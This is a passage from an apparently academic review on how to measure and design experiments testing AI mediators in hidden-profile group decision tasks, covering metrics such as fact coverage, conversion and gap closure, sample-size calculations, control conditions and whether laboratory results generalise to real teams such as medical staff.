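Participants' satisfaction is just as unreliable a guide to decisions. Parisi and colleagues studied 879 people across two experiments and found that participants preferred AI facilitation, although it did not significantly increase agreement. The smaller experiment compared three models, and participants preferred the two that wrote most, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Each wrote more than 500 words in a five-minute discussion, compared with 226 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and group members took slightly fewer turns with them. Three models are too few to show that people like wordy facilitators,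 but a developer who tuned a mediator on ratings alone could end up with one that talks so much that group members say less.

### Coverage and facts per message

Coverage is closer to what a hidden profile requires:

coverage = different facts mentioned at least once / facts available.

An evaluator should count the shared facts a group discusses separately from the unshared ones, because a rise in the total may consist mostly of facts that everyone already had.

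Zercher and colleagues' task had 16 shared facts and 24 unshared ones. Teams without AI mentioned 39.0% of the unshared facts, or about 9.3, and teams with the partly informed AI mentioned 57.6%, or about 13.8. The increase may not mean that people pooled more of what they knew, because eight of the 24 unshared facts were on the AI's own sheet and a team could read those off the screen. If teams mentioned all eight, they mentioned only 5.8 of the 16 facts that people held, or 36%, which is no better than without AI. If they mentioned six of the eight, they mentioned 49% of the facts that people held.

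The true value may be closer to the lower figure, because teams discussed the AI's unshared facts about twice as intensively as their own. When a mediator has facts, coverage should count the facts that people supplied separately from those the AI supplied. Otherwise, an AI that just lists its facts will look like one that helps people share theirs.

Coverage also counts every fact equally. A group can cover three more facts that barely change how the options compare, much as the groups in Alsobay and colleagues' study did with an AI facilitator.

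Longer discussions usually cover more, so some researchers also calculate density:

facts per message = different facts mentioned / messages sent by members.

In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, the AI raised this ratio by 0.067, or about one extra fact for every 15 messages. This increase was informative because the number of facts rose while the number of messages hardly changed. The ratio can also rise because people talk less. A group that mentions 15 facts in 50 messages scores 0.30, and one that mentions the same 15 facts in 40 messages scores 0.375. That difference is larger than the AI's effect, even though both groups shared the same information. Members can also raise the ratio by putting several facts in each message.

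Adjusting statistically for the amount of talk has a similar weakness. Córdova and colleagues found that groups with private facilitators repeated shared facts half as much, but only after such an adjustment. The raw counts did not differ significantly. Since a facilitator can change how much a group says and how many attributes it covers, the adjusted figure describes how groups talked but does not cleanly estimate the AI's effect.

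### Bias towards shared facts

If S is the coverage of shared facts and U the coverage of unshared facts, Zercher and colleagues measure the bias as

bias = S / (S + U).

A value of 50% means the group mentioned the same proportion of shared and unshared facts, and a higher value means it favoured shared facts. For teams without AI, the value is 57.6 / (57.6 + 39.0), or 59.7%.

| Team | Shared coverage | Unshared coverage | Bias | Best candidate's lead on the average list | Teams choosing the best candidate |
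|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 57.6% | 39.0% | 59.7% | 1.2 points | 28.0% |
| Partly informed AI | 86.1% | 57.6% | 59.9% | 1.7 points | 28.6% |
| Fully informed AI | 81.5% | 78.7% | 50.9% | 4.6 points | 67.9% |

With the partly informed AI, coverage of shared and unshared facts each rose by nearly half, so the bias toward shared facts did not change. The proportion of teams that chose correctly did not change either. Someone who looked only at coverage of unshared facts would have expected better decisions.

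The fifth column helps explain why they did not come. In this task, mentioning every unshared fact reveals six strengths of the best candidate and six weaknesses of each rival, which puts the best candidate 12 points further ahead. Mentioning every shared fact reduces that lead by six points. The best candidate's average lead over each rival is therefore 12U − 6S, where U and S are the fractions of unshared and shared facts mentioned, assuming members mention facts for and against each candidate at the same rate. The partly informed AI added only half a point to the lead, because the extra shared facts cancelled most of the benefit of the extra unshared ones.

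By the same formula, the best candidate is ahead whenever U is more than half of S, which means a bias below 67%. The average list therefore still favoured the right candidate at a bias of 60%. The threshold depends on how the experimenter distributed the facts, and the neutral value of 50% has no special importance for the decision.

The ratio also doesn't measure how much a group said. A group that mentions only 5% of each kind of fact still gets a perfect 50%. A mediator could reduce the bias by discouraging people from mentioning shared facts, without drawing out any new ones.

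### Conversion

Conversion leaves out the groups that never brought up enough evidence for the best option:

conversion = groups that chose the best option when their facts supported it / all groups whose facts supported it.

Alsobay and colleagues used equal-weights scoring to decide which city a group's facts supported. A city gained one point for each good fact that members mentioned about it and lost one for each bad fact. The group would have chosen the city with the highest total if it had simply added up what its members said.

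| Condition | Groups | Facts mentioned favoured the best city | Chose the best city | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 70 | 42 (60%) | 22 (31%) | 52% |
| Opening message | 71 | 34 (48%) | 15 (21%) | 44% |
| Human facilitator | 70 | 33 (47%) | 21 (30%) | 64% |
| AI facilitator | 70 | 44 (63%) | 16 (23%) | 36% |

The percentages in the last column are upper limits on conversion, because the successes may include groups that chose the best city even though the facts they mentioned favoured another. Those groups do not belong in the calculation. Of the 44 groups with the AI whose facts favoured the best city, at least 28 chose another, compared with at least 20 of 42 without help.

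Alsobay and colleagues compared how often groups had facts supporting one city but chose another. The differences across the four conditions fell just short of statistical significance (p = .057). This is not enough to establish that the AI made groups worse at using evidence, but it is a reason to look for such harm in the next experiment.

Weighting the facts equally also assumes that people should care about them equally. Before the experiment, 119 other people rated the facts and mostly agreed with the researchers about which were positive, negative or neutral, although some facts meant to be neutral seemed mildly positive. People who agree that a fact is positive may still disagree about how much it matters.

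The groups did not weigh points for each city equally. In a statistical model of their choices, each extra point for the best city, Eldoron, multiplied the odds of choosing it over the decoy, Myloria, by about 1.5, while each extra point for Myloria cut those odds by about half. If a group's facts give Eldoron four points and Myloria three, equal-weights scoring favors Eldoron, but the model predicts that such groups will prefer Myloria by nearly two to one. The model describes a pattern across groups and doesn't show what effect adding a fact would have. Still, it suggests reporting conversion separately for narrow and wide leads.

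A mediator can also lower conversion while improving decisions. Suppose that 40 of 100 groups without AI mention enough facts to support the best option, and 24 of those 40 choose it, for a conversion of 60%. A mediator gets another 30 groups to mention just enough facts, and six of them choose the best option. Conversion falls to 30 out of 70, or 43%, although six more groups succeeded and none did worse. The comparison is misleading because the mediator changed which groups are in the denominator.

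Giving every group all the facts removes this problem. Li and colleagues forced their agents to disclose everything, which made coverage complete in every group. Accuracy then measured how well the groups used the facts. An experimenter could do the same with people by showing them the full list after they had formed their preferences, then comparing groups with and without a mediator.

If success requires a unanimous vote, conversion (turning the facts mentioned into correct decisions) partly measures agreement. Córdova and colleagues report exploratory evidence that private facilitators were better at conversion. They suggest that once one member had enough information to identify the best candidate, the facilitators may have helped the group reach a unanimous vote. That could happen without the other two members weighing the facts any better.

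### Solution rate

The solution rate is the measure that matters most to anyone who wants good decisions:

solution rate = groups that choose the best option / all groups.

Checking whether a group chose correctly is simple only if there is a rule for deciding what the group chose. One rule requires a unanimous vote, another requires a majority, and a third counts the proportion of members who chose correctly. Li and colleagues told some GPT-4.1 agents to be very confrontational, and afterwards 25.8% of the agents voted correctly, but no group had a correct majority. The same discussions therefore look moderately successful under the third rule and completely unsuccessful under the other two.

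The choice of rule matters little when groups nearly always agree, as they did in Alsobay and colleagues' study, but a good deal when many votes are split. Researchers need only publish every member's final vote to let readers apply either rule.

A solution rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which options members favoured at the start. Zercher and colleagues note that 28% is close to the rate expected from guessing among four candidates. But groups whose members all start out favouring the decoy aren't guessing, and for them 28% would be an achievement. In groups where many members already favour the best option, 28% could mean that discussion had no effect or made the decision worse.

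A higher rate also doesn't show whether the answer came from the members or from a well-informed AI, so researchers need to measure coverage and conversion as well.

### Gap closure

Gap closure takes account of the starting point and of how hard the task is with all the facts:

gap closure = (accuracy after discussion − accuracy before discussion) / (accuracy with full information − accuracy before discussion).

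A value of 0 means that discussion gained nothing, and 1 means that it gained as much as handing everyone the facts. In Li and colleagues' experiment with people, 12.5% of participants chose correctly before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% of those with full information. So

gap closure = (0.385 − 0.125) / (0.604 − 0.125) = 0.260 / 0.479 = 0.54.

In the human groups, discussion achieved a little over half of the possible gain. For GPT-4.1 agents on the same three tasks, the share was (0.233 − 0.008) / (0.733 − 0.008), or 0.31. The raw accuracies, 38.5% for people and 23.3% for agents, understate this difference because the agents did better than people when they had all the facts, and so had more to gain from discussion.

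Li and colleagues used this idea to identify models that were strong at collective reasoning. A model had to exceed 80% accuracy with full information and close more than 40% of the gap. The human participants closed more than 40% of the gap but did not exceed 80% accuracy with full information.

The 60.4% ceiling deserves the most scrutiny because it comes from individuals who had not yet discussed the problem, and discussion can help even people who have all the facts. In Stasser and Titus's original experiment, discussion raised support for the best candidate from 67% to 85% among members with full information. If it had raised accuracy with full information from 60.4% to 80% here, gap closure would be 0.260 / 0.675, or 0.39. The better ceiling is the accuracy of fully informed people after they have talked for the same length of time.

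Dividing by a small gap also makes trivial gains look large. If accuracy is 33% before discussion and 40% with full information, a rise of four percentage points closes 57% of the gap. A seven-point gap leaves too little room to test a mediator, whatever the ratio.

An evaluator can measure a mediator's benefit by subtracting the share of the gap that groups close without it from the share they close with it. Suppose accuracy starts at 5% and reaches 85% with full information. Groups that reach 30% without AI have closed 31% of the gap, and groups that reach 45% with AI have closed 50%, so the mediator closes another 19% of the gap. Alsobay and colleagues tested four conditions, none with full information, so their results can't show how much of the possible gain groups missed.

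### Errors in counting facts

Coverage, bias and conversion all depend on somebody deciding which facts a message mentions. This is easy when a member writes "Eldoron is humid", but harder when another replies "yes, same problem as the last one".

Zercher and colleagues had two assistants independently code the same ten videos. Their agreement was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The assistants then coded all the usable discussions, about 22.5 hours in total. The researchers lost 11 of the 81 videos to technical faults, including six of the 28 from teams with the partly informed AI. For those teams, the coverage figures are therefore based on 22 teams, while the accuracy figure is based on all 28.

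Coders agree less about what a message is for. Two coders for Córdova and colleagues sorted the messages in 22% of the transcripts by purpose, and their agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale. Agreement was lowest for messages agreeing with a choice of candidate, the category in which the AI had its clearest effect. Coding errors usually obscure a difference between conditions, but they can create a false one if coders judge a message differently when they can see an AI in the conversation.

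Alsobay and colleagues had GPT-4o read each transcript and list the facts in every message. Its lists exactly matched their own coding for 95% of the 272 messages they checked, which came from five discussions. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because 177 of the messages contained no facts, so a program that never found any would have matched on 65%.

In all 14 mismatches, GPT-4o missed a fact that the researchers recognised as implied. The mismatches were among the 95 messages that contained facts, so GPT-4o got about 15% of those messages wrong. Those messages contained at least 120 mentions of facts, so it missed up to 12% of mentions. The effect on coverage is probably smaller, since a group may state the same fact plainly at another point.

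The researchers also checked the coding without reading every message. Their facilitators had no facts, so any fact in a facilitator's message should already have appeared in a member's message. Only two of 1,133 facilitator messages failed this test.

They argue that the remaining errors probably affect all conditions alike. That may be true, but an AI that asks direct questions could lead members to state facts more explicitly, making them easier for a model to detect. Suppose groups in two conditions each mention 15 facts, and the coder misses 12% in one condition and 6% in the other. The counts would be 13.2 and 14.1, a difference of 0.9 caused entirely by coding errors. That is much smaller than the AI's 2.9-fact increase in coverage, but large enough to matter when testing a mediator with a smaller effect. Five transcripts are too few to tell whether error rates differ between conditions.

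A better check would use transcripts from every condition and report how many facts the coder missed and how many it wrongly added in messages that contain facts. Human coders should work from copies with the AI's messages removed, where the conversation still makes sense without them. They should also mark facts that a member misstated, since a group that hears the wrong version of a fact has not covered it.

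### Confidence and later recall

In every condition of Alsobay and colleagues' study, most groups chose the wrong city, yet participants generally rated their own success highly, with or without a facilitator. A mediator that makes a group more certain of a wrong choice also makes it less inclined to check the decision later, and the solution rate doesn't measure that harm.

To measure this, an evaluator can ask each member privately how likely it is that the group chose the best option. Average confidence minus the solution rate gives overconfidence. If members are 80% confident on average and 25% of groups are right, they are overconfident by 55 percentage points. The Brier score does the same job for individual answers:

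Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the group was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. After a wrong choice, someone who was 90% sure scores 0.81 and someone who was 50% sure scores 0.25. A mediator could reduce overconfidence just by making everyone doubtful, so an evaluator should also check that members are more confident when their group is right than when it is wrong. All members of a group share one outcome, so this takes many groups.

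Recall can help explain poor conversion. Members may ignore a colleague's fact because they never took it in, or because they remember it and think it unimportant. If they write down what they remember after the discussion, the evaluator can calculate

new recall = facts learned from others and remembered correctly / facts that only others had at the start.

High recall of new facts with a wrong choice suggests that members discounted the facts, while low recall suggests that they missed or forgot them. Zercher and colleagues could not make this distinction because they tested recall only before the discussion, to check that participants had studied their sheets. Recall is also biased toward repeated facts, so a mediator that keeps restating a few facts will raise recall of those few. Members should take the recall test without their sheets or the chat in view.

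### A minimum set

An experiment on an AI mediator should report at least the following:

1. The solution rate under a rule fixed in advance, together with every member's final vote.
2. Accuracy before discussion and with full information, so that readers can calculate gap closure.
3. Coverage of shared and unshared facts, with any facts the AI supplied counted separately.
4. The number of groups whose facts did and did not support the best option, and how many in each category chose it.

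The fourth item is only four numbers per condition, and it would have let us calculate actual conversion rates for Alsobay and colleagues' groups instead of only upper limits. The third and fourth items both need an error rate for the fact coding.

Message counts, speaking balance and satisfaction are worth reporting because they can show a mediator's drawbacks, and people will stop using one they find tiring or intrusive. Facts per message and the bias ratio add little once a study reports coverage of both shared and unshared facts. Measuring confidence takes one extra question, so there is little reason to leave it out. A recall test takes longer and is most useful when earlier work has found that groups mention the right facts and then choose wrongly.

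## How should an experiment on an AI mediator be designed?

A higher solution rate with an AI mediator can have several causes. The groups may have needed only a reminder to share information, or the mediator's messages may have slowed them down. The mediator's instructions may have contained a hint, or any agent that argues with the majority may raise the solution rate on this task. A good design rules out each of these explanations. The simplest version uses groups of three who discuss a choice in a text chat and earn a bonus for the right decision.

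### Comparison groups

| Condition | What the groups get | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator | Only the chat | The groups would have done as well alone |
| Static reminder | One opening message saying that members may have different information | A single sentence would have done as well |
| Trained human facilitator | A professional who has none of the facts | Existing human help works better |
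| Talk-matched agent | An AI that posts as much as the mediator but gives no tailored help | Any agent that interrupts as often has the same effect |
| Full information | All the facts for every member, and no mediator | The task is too hard, or the "best" option is a matter of taste |

Córdova and colleagues compared their facilitators only with no facilitation, because most groups meet without a facilitator. That comparison suits someone deciding whether to add an AI to a meeting, but it can't show whether any benefit came from the AI's advice. Alsobay and colleagues added comparisons with a reminder and with human facilitators, but the humans were untrained volunteers.

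Professional facilitators are expensive. Alsobay and colleagues looked up 316 Americans who do this work and found that the middle half charged $1,500 to $3,000 a day. At 20 short sessions a day, 187 sessions would take about ten days and cost $15,000 to $30,000. Several facilitators should share the sessions so that the result doesn't depend on one person's skill.

The talk-matched agent is the hardest condition to build. One method is to run the real mediator silently in the background. Whenever it would have posted, the software instead posts a general remark of the same length, about the time left or how the chat works. These remarks must not mention sharing information, or they become repeated reminders to do so. The two agents should also post at similar speeds. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open platform for group experiments on which AI agents began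 to dominate the chat once faster models arrived. The developers added a words-per-minute setting that imitates typing delays, which a researcher could set to the same value for both agents.

Groups with full information should discuss for as long as the other groups. Their success rate is a reference point that other groups may exceed. The language models that Babu and colleagues tested usually did better with divided facts and a controller than with full information and no discussion.

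### Sessions where the majority is right

In a strong hidden profile, the early favourite is always wrong. If there are only two options, an agent that always recommends the less popular one will be right every time without understanding anything. With three options, the same agent can still steer groups away from the favourite.

Some existing systems come close to this rule. Lee and colleagues' agent posted a counterargument every eight messages, whether or not the majority had a good case. Babu and colleagues' controller is more selective. It flags premature consensus when the agents' average confidence in the leading answer passes 70% early in the discussion and the latest message added little evidence. But a group that is right from the start can also meet these conditions, and Babu and colleagues tested the controller only on tasks with divided evidence.

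Suppose two mediators do equally well on hidden profiles. The Opposer argues against whatever the group favours, while the Asker requests facts that nobody has mentioned. In ordinary decisions, unlike in a hidden profile, members' own facts already point to the best option.

| | Hidden profiles solved | Ordinary decisions right | Overall, if one decision in five is a hidden profile |
|---|---|---|---|
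| No mediator | 30% | 90% | 78% |
| Opposer | 45% | 70% | 65% |
| Asker | 45% | 90% | 81% |

In an experiment with only hidden profiles, this would look like a tie. Yet overall, groups do worse with the Opposer than with no mediator. The Opposer gains 15 points on each hidden profile and loses 20 on each ordinary decision, so it helps on balance only if more than 57% of decisions are hidden profiles.

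The researcher can make an ordinary session from the same facts. In the example with three judges, all three would learn the same three strengths of A and the same three weaknesses of B. Of the remaining twelve facts, each judge would get one strength and one weakness of each candidate. Every judge then sees four strengths and one weakness for A, and one strength and four weaknesses for B, so all three start out favouring A. Each sheet still has ten facts, six of them shared, and the pooled facts are the same in both versions, so nobody can tell the versions apart by the amount of information.

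Some ordinary sessions should start with two members in favour of the best option and one against. If all three favour it from the start, they may be so confident that even a harmful mediator can't change their minds.

### What the mediator may know

A fair rule is that the mediator may know only what it could learn in a real meeting.

| Knowledge | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the options | Only those that members mention | With all the facts, it could solve the task alone |
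| Who holds which facts | Only if members tell it | Real meetings rarely have such a list |
| The scoring rule | Only if members have it too | Otherwise it could guide them with a standard they lack |
| That the task is a hidden profile | No, though it may know that members' information may differ | Otherwise opposing the favourite is a winning strategy |

An auditor should read the complete prompt, including the examples and the order of the options, because it can contain accidental hints. Alsobay and colleagues' prompt lists the best of the three cities, Eldoron, first. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, the right choice was always Candidate A, and their example summary starts with a Candidate A who has two exceptional ratings. These details may not have affected the results, but a model with even a slight bias towards the first option would have had an unfair advantage. Shuffling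 the names and order for every group removes the problem.

The auditor can also test for hints directly by giving the model its instructions without any conversation and asking which option is best. With three options and 300 attempts, the model should pick the right one about 100 times if the instructions contain no hints. More than about 116 correct picks would suggest that they do.

The wording of each mediator's task also needs scrutiny. Córdova and colleagues told their devil's advocate to give "strong reasons for the rival candidate" but also not to invent ratings. When members have said little about the rival, it may be hard for a model to follow both instructions. Researchers could catch invented facts by checking each of the mediator's messages against the earlier conversation.

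Researchers should fix the model version and prompt before the first real session and log every call. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, 26 of 420 scheduled messages never went out, mostly because the AI had sent the last message or the group had not started talking. They rightly kept all the affected groups in the analysis, since a mediator in a real meeting will sometimes fail too.

### False and irrelevant facts

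In a typical hidden profile task, every unshared fact is true and most favour the best option, so a mediator that promotes anything only one person knows will do well. In a real meeting, that person may have misremembered or be repeating a rumour.

Some sessions should include a false private fact that another member's sheet can expose. One sheet might state that a candidate has never managed anyone, while another lists the team that the candidate led last year. Without the second sheet, the group could not tell that the claim was false, so believing it would not be a mistake. A useful mediator would ask whether anyone has information that bears on the claim. The researcher should tell participants about the false fact afterwards.

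The false fact also has to carry enough weight to change the ranking. In Córdova and colleagues' task, the best candidate has four exceptional ratings and the other two have three each, so one wrong rating could leave all three tied. In the example with three judges, A leads by six points, so one false fact of ordinary weight would still leave A in first place.

Other sessions should include a private fact that is true but irrelevant, to see whether the mediator wastes the group's time on it. A separate sample of people needs to rate all the facts first. When Alsobay and colleagues did this, they found that 25 of the 30 facts were each considered a dealbreaker by fewer than 5% of raters. The most serious fact, that residents had complained about noise from large events, was a dealbreaker for 17%. A fact like that lets someone reject a city for a sensible reason that the scoring rule doesn't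 count.

### How many groups?

Group decisions are pass or fail, so experiments need many groups. To detect a rise in the solution rate from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size) at the 5% significance level, the number of groups per condition is about

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p is the average of p₁ and p₂. Alsobay and colleagues' groups succeeded 31% of the time without help. For a rise to 45%, p is 0.38 and

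n = (1.345 + 0.571)² / 0.14² = 3.67 / 0.0196, or about 187.

| Groups per condition | Smallest rise from 31% that the experiment can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 46 | to 60% |
| 70 | to 54% |
| 100 | to 50% |
| 187 | to 45% |
| 360 | to 41% |

Alsobay and colleagues had about 70 groups per condition. They chose that number to have a 70% chance of detecting whether groups mentioned two extra facts, not to detect a change in decisions. If their AI had raised the solution rate to 45%, they would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting the increase.

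Small experiments can also overestimate the size of an effect. With 46 groups per condition, as in Córdova and colleagues' experiment, a measured gain is statistically significant only if it is about 20 points or more. If the true gain were 12 points, every significant gain would be an overestimate.

The group is the unit of analysis because its members share one discussion. Seventy groups of five cast 350 votes, but votes within a group are correlated. If that correlation is r, the votes carry as much information as 350 / (1 + 4r) independent ones, or about 76 when r is 0.9. If the mediator had no effect, a researcher who treated all 350 votes as independent would still find one about 36% of the time, instead of 5%.

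For the same reason, each group should make only one scored decision. A group that discovers it was misled will be suspicious the next time.

Ordinary sessions instead test whether the mediator does harm. If 90% of groups choose correctly without help, about 112 groups per condition give an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than ten percentage points, provided the mediator does no harm. The same number is reasonable for sessions with a false fact. If 70% of groups choose correctly without help in those sessions, 112 groups per condition are enough to detect a fall to about 52%.

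| Condition | Hidden profile | Majority right | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 187 | 112 | 112 |
| AI mediator | 187 | 112 | 112 |
| Talk-matched agent | 187 | – | – |
| Static reminder | 187 | – | – |
| Trained human facilitator | 187 | – | – |
| Full information | 50 | – | – |

This comes to 1,433 groups and 4,299 participants, nearly three times as many people as Alsobay and colleagues recruited. Paying each person $3.75, as they did, would cost about $16,000 before bonuses, recruitment fees and facilitators. With less money, the conditions to keep are hidden profiles with no mediator, the AI mediator or the talk-matched agent, ordinary decisions with no mediator or the AI mediator, and full information. These conditions need 835 groups.

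Comparing the AI with several other conditions raises the risk of a false positive. The researcher can control this risk by testing the AI in a fixed order, first against no mediator, then against the talk-matched agent, then against the reminder, and stopping at the first result that isn't significant. Running all three tests at once with a stricter significance threshold instead would require about 250 groups per condition.

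### Dropouts and exclusions

One person leaving can ruin a session, because the group loses the facts that only that person had. Córdova and colleagues excluded 26% of their groups, mostly for missing final votes but a few because one member had sent no messages. Alsobay and colleagues excluded 11% under similar rules.

Excluding groups with a silent member is a particular problem for this kind of experiment. If a mediator gets a quiet person to type one message, that group stays in the analysis, while a similar group without a mediator is excluded. The remaining groups with and without a mediator are no longer comparable.

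Exclusion rates can also differ between conditions. Alsobay and colleagues lost 15 of 85 groups with a human facilitator (18%) and about 9% of the others. They point out that the human-facilitated groups had six people instead of five, so there were more chances for someone to leave. But a sixth person should raise a 9% loss only to about 11%. The remaining difference could be chance, or some volunteers may have disliked being facilitators.

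The researcher can avoid most of these losses by assigning conditions late. Participants would first read the instructions, pass a comprehension check, study their sheets and record a preference. The software would assign a group to a condition only when all three members were ready. Qian and colleagues' platform has a waiting area for this purpose and shows whether each person is still active. Over 12 months, its users sent 527 attention checks, and participants passed 75% of them. The platform can also replace someone mid-session, but in this experiment replacements should stop once discussion begins, since a newcomer would have missed part of the evidence.

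The main analysis should then include every group that started talking. Under majority rule, two matching votes out of three settle the decision even if the third is missing, whereas under a unanimity rule any missing vote prevents a decision. Groups that reach no decision count as failures, and a second analysis can check whether leaving them out changes the result. The researcher should report how many groups dropped out of each condition and recruit extra groups to make up for the losses. If 15% of groups fail to finish, 220 must start for 187 to remain.

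### Several scenarios, and tasks the model has seen

Each large experiment used only one scenario, so its results may partly reflect that particular set of cities or professors. Suppose the mediator's benefit varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. An experiment with one scenario could misestimate the average benefit by up to about 20 points, however many groups it had. Spreading the groups over eight scenarios would reduce that error to about seven points and leave roughly 23 groups per scenario in each hidden profile condition.

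New scenarios need testing on people, because a task that suits models may not suit people. Only 60% of human participants chose correctly with full information on Li and colleagues' three handwritten tasks. A researcher can test individual participants against the thresholds that Li and colleagues used for models, which are at least 80% correct with full information and at most 20% correct with only their own facts.

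Writing new tasks also protects against leakage, where the task was in the model's training data. Li and colleagues have released all 65 HiddenBench tasks online, and Ruan and colleagues reused them with the scenarios, facts and answer options unchanged. Alsobay and colleagues adapted their task from Grogan Air, a published business-school exercise about hiring an airline executive, and changed the content to fictional cities. But their paper names Eldoron as the best choice, so a model trained on it could already have the answer before the discussion starts.

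Changing the names helps, but a model may still recognise a hidden profile task. Its training data probably includes many descriptions of such tasks, so it may infer that the unpopular option is the right one. Ordinary sessions are the best protection against this because the inference is wrong in them. The researcher should keep new scenarios private until data collection ends and then publish them for others to check, even though this will make them less useful for testing later models.

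Participants can also get outside help. Alsobay and colleagues blocked copying from the fact sheets, partly to stop participants from pasting them into a chatbot, and let each person take part only once.

### Preregistration and open platforms

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting data. The plan for a mediator experiment should name the solution rate as the main outcome and state how votes become a group decision. It should also fix the order of the tests, the largest acceptable harm on ordinary decisions, the exclusion rules, the model version and the full prompt. Alsobay and colleagues preregistered the number of facts mentioned as their main outcome, so their findings on decisions are exploratory. They also listed their departures from the plan, such as accepting some participants whose completion codes did not appear.

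Two open-source platforms, GRAIL and Empirica, make an experiment of this size practical. Alsobay and colleagues released the Group-AI Interaction Laboratory (GRAIL), which can show each participant different material and lets researchers control when the AI speaks. GRAIL runs on Empirica, which *Virtual lab for high-throughput macro-level experiments* describes as handling random assignment, synchronisation and data collection. GRAIL suits a hidden profile task more directly because its developers built it for one.

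Deliberate Lab requires no programming for standard chats, surveys and votes. One psychology team used it to run 250 groups of four and estimated that building the software themselves would have taken at least two to three months. Unusual tasks may need custom code, as a three-person bargaining game did. Experimenters can change an agent's prompt during a live session, which is useful in a pilot, but they should not do this in the real experiment. The public version deletes experiment data after six months, so researchers need to download their records before then.

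Alsobay and colleagues also released 14,343 messages from their experiment, along with every request to the AI and every reply it gave. A developer can feed these conversations to a new mediator to see when it would have spoken and what it would have said. This is a cheap way to find repetitive or badly timed messages before paying participants, though it can't show how the groups would have responded.

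## Do results from the task carry over to real groups?

Even a well-designed experiment may be a poor guide to what an AI mediator would do in a hospital or on a hiring committee. Participants choose among invented options, using facts the experimenter wrote, with people they may never meet again. In *From Cooperative to Motivated Information Sharing in Groups* (2004), Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero argued that hidden profile research had assumed that group members cooperate. In their view, members of real groups choose what to mention, and to whom, according to their own goals.

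Sohrab, Waller and Kaplan (2015) reviewed three decades of this research and concluded that variations on Stasser and Titus's design had "reached maturity". They called for studies in new settings that are closer to the changing, complicated way teams handle information.

A laboratory effect can be real without explaining much outside the laboratory. *Unjustified Generalization* makes this point about stereotype threat, the idea that anxiety about confirming a negative stereotype lowers people's test scores. Even if the effect were large and replicated every time, we would not know how much of the real gap in scores it explains. Likewise, hidden profile experiments show that dividing the facts among group members can lead to a bad decision, but not how many real decisions fail for this reason.

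### One right answer and facts of known weight

Some real decisions have a right answer. A patient has a particular disease and a machine has a particular fault, even if nobody can confirm it until later. The assumption that there is a right answer fits hiring less well, because reasonable people can disagree about what makes a good colleague.

Groups also do more than choose among options. In *Collective Choice, Collaboration, and Communication*, Stasser and Abele (2020) review hidden profiles alongside research on whether groups solve problems as well as their best member (weak synergy) or better (strong synergy). A strong hidden profile requires something like strong synergy, since no member's own facts point to the answer. A real team may already include someone who is right and need only to recognise who it is. A mediator that helps with this could be useful at work and still achieve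 nothing on a strong hidden profile.

Most groups still chose badly when Lightle and colleagues gave every rating a fixed value in money, so uncertainty about how much each fact matters can't fully explain the failures. *Does information sharing always improve team decision making* applied the task to a business decision, new product development, and concluded that sharing information did not lead to the best decision when members held different facts. Dennis, and later Alsobay and colleagues, found similar results with other scenarios.

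Real facts can also be wrong or out of date, which researchers can imitate by including false facts in some sessions.

### Cooperative strangers

Sharika and colleagues formed groups in which no two members reported knowing each other. People who have worked together may handle unshared facts better. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale (1996) asked groups of three to identify the guilty suspect in a case. When every member had all the clues, groups of strangers did best. When each member had some clues that nobody else had, groups in which at least two members knew each other did best. Strangers tended to combine their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information.

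Experiments with strangers may therefore exaggerate how badly established teams do and how much a mediator could help them. But colleagues also have careers and rivalries to think about. Toma and Butera found that competition can lead members to withhold unshared facts, and people can hold back for less selfish reasons too. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, note that people who expect to justify their opinions may move towards the majority view, or spend the meeting defending a position they took earlier. They also mention plane crashes and surgical errors in which junior staff kept valid concerns to themselves or senior colleagues ignored them.

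Familiarity and office politics have opposite effects, so a result from strangers could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about a real team. Researchers could find out which by recruiting existing groups. *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams* describes four rounds of a hidden profile task with 16 students from one medical fraternity. The researchers scored each student's status in the club from 1 for a new member to 9 for the president. Sixteen people are far too few to test a mediator, but a larger study of the same kind would show whether a mediator can get someone to share a fact in front of a superior.

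### A single short meeting

Laboratory discussions are short, but the time limit isn't always the reason. Sharika and colleagues allowed 15 minutes, and their groups took an average of 8.6 minutes. Groups that chose correctly talked for about a minute longer than those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

A bigger difference is that real decisions draw on earlier conversations. *Dropping the baton*, a 2025 study of emergency physicians, describes patient care as a relay in which each doctor's choice of what to pass on shapes how the next one sees the case. If a fact has a 90% chance of being passed on at each handover, it has a 27% chance of being lost within three. A mediator that joins the final meeting can't recover a lost fact by questioning people who never heard it.

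Unlike laboratory groups, real groups can also order another test, phone a referee or put off the decision. A mediator might be most useful when it points out that nobody present knows something important and asks who could find out. The standard task does not measure this, because the members together already hold all the facts they need.

### Diagnosis by medical teams

Studies of medical teams provide some of the best evidence that the problem extends beyond students choosing fictional political candidates. Christensen and Larson (1993) point out in *Collaborative medical decision making* that doctors often have to combine what they know, for example in morning rounds, case conferences and consultations.

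Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, studied 24 teams, each with a resident (a doctor in specialist training), an intern (a more junior doctor) and a third-year medical student. Before meeting, the three members watched different versions of a videotaped interview with an actor playing a patient. Some information appeared in all three versions and some in only one. The team then discussed the case and listed possible diagnoses, repeating the process for a second patient. In half of the cases, the correct diagnosis depended on information that only one member had seen.

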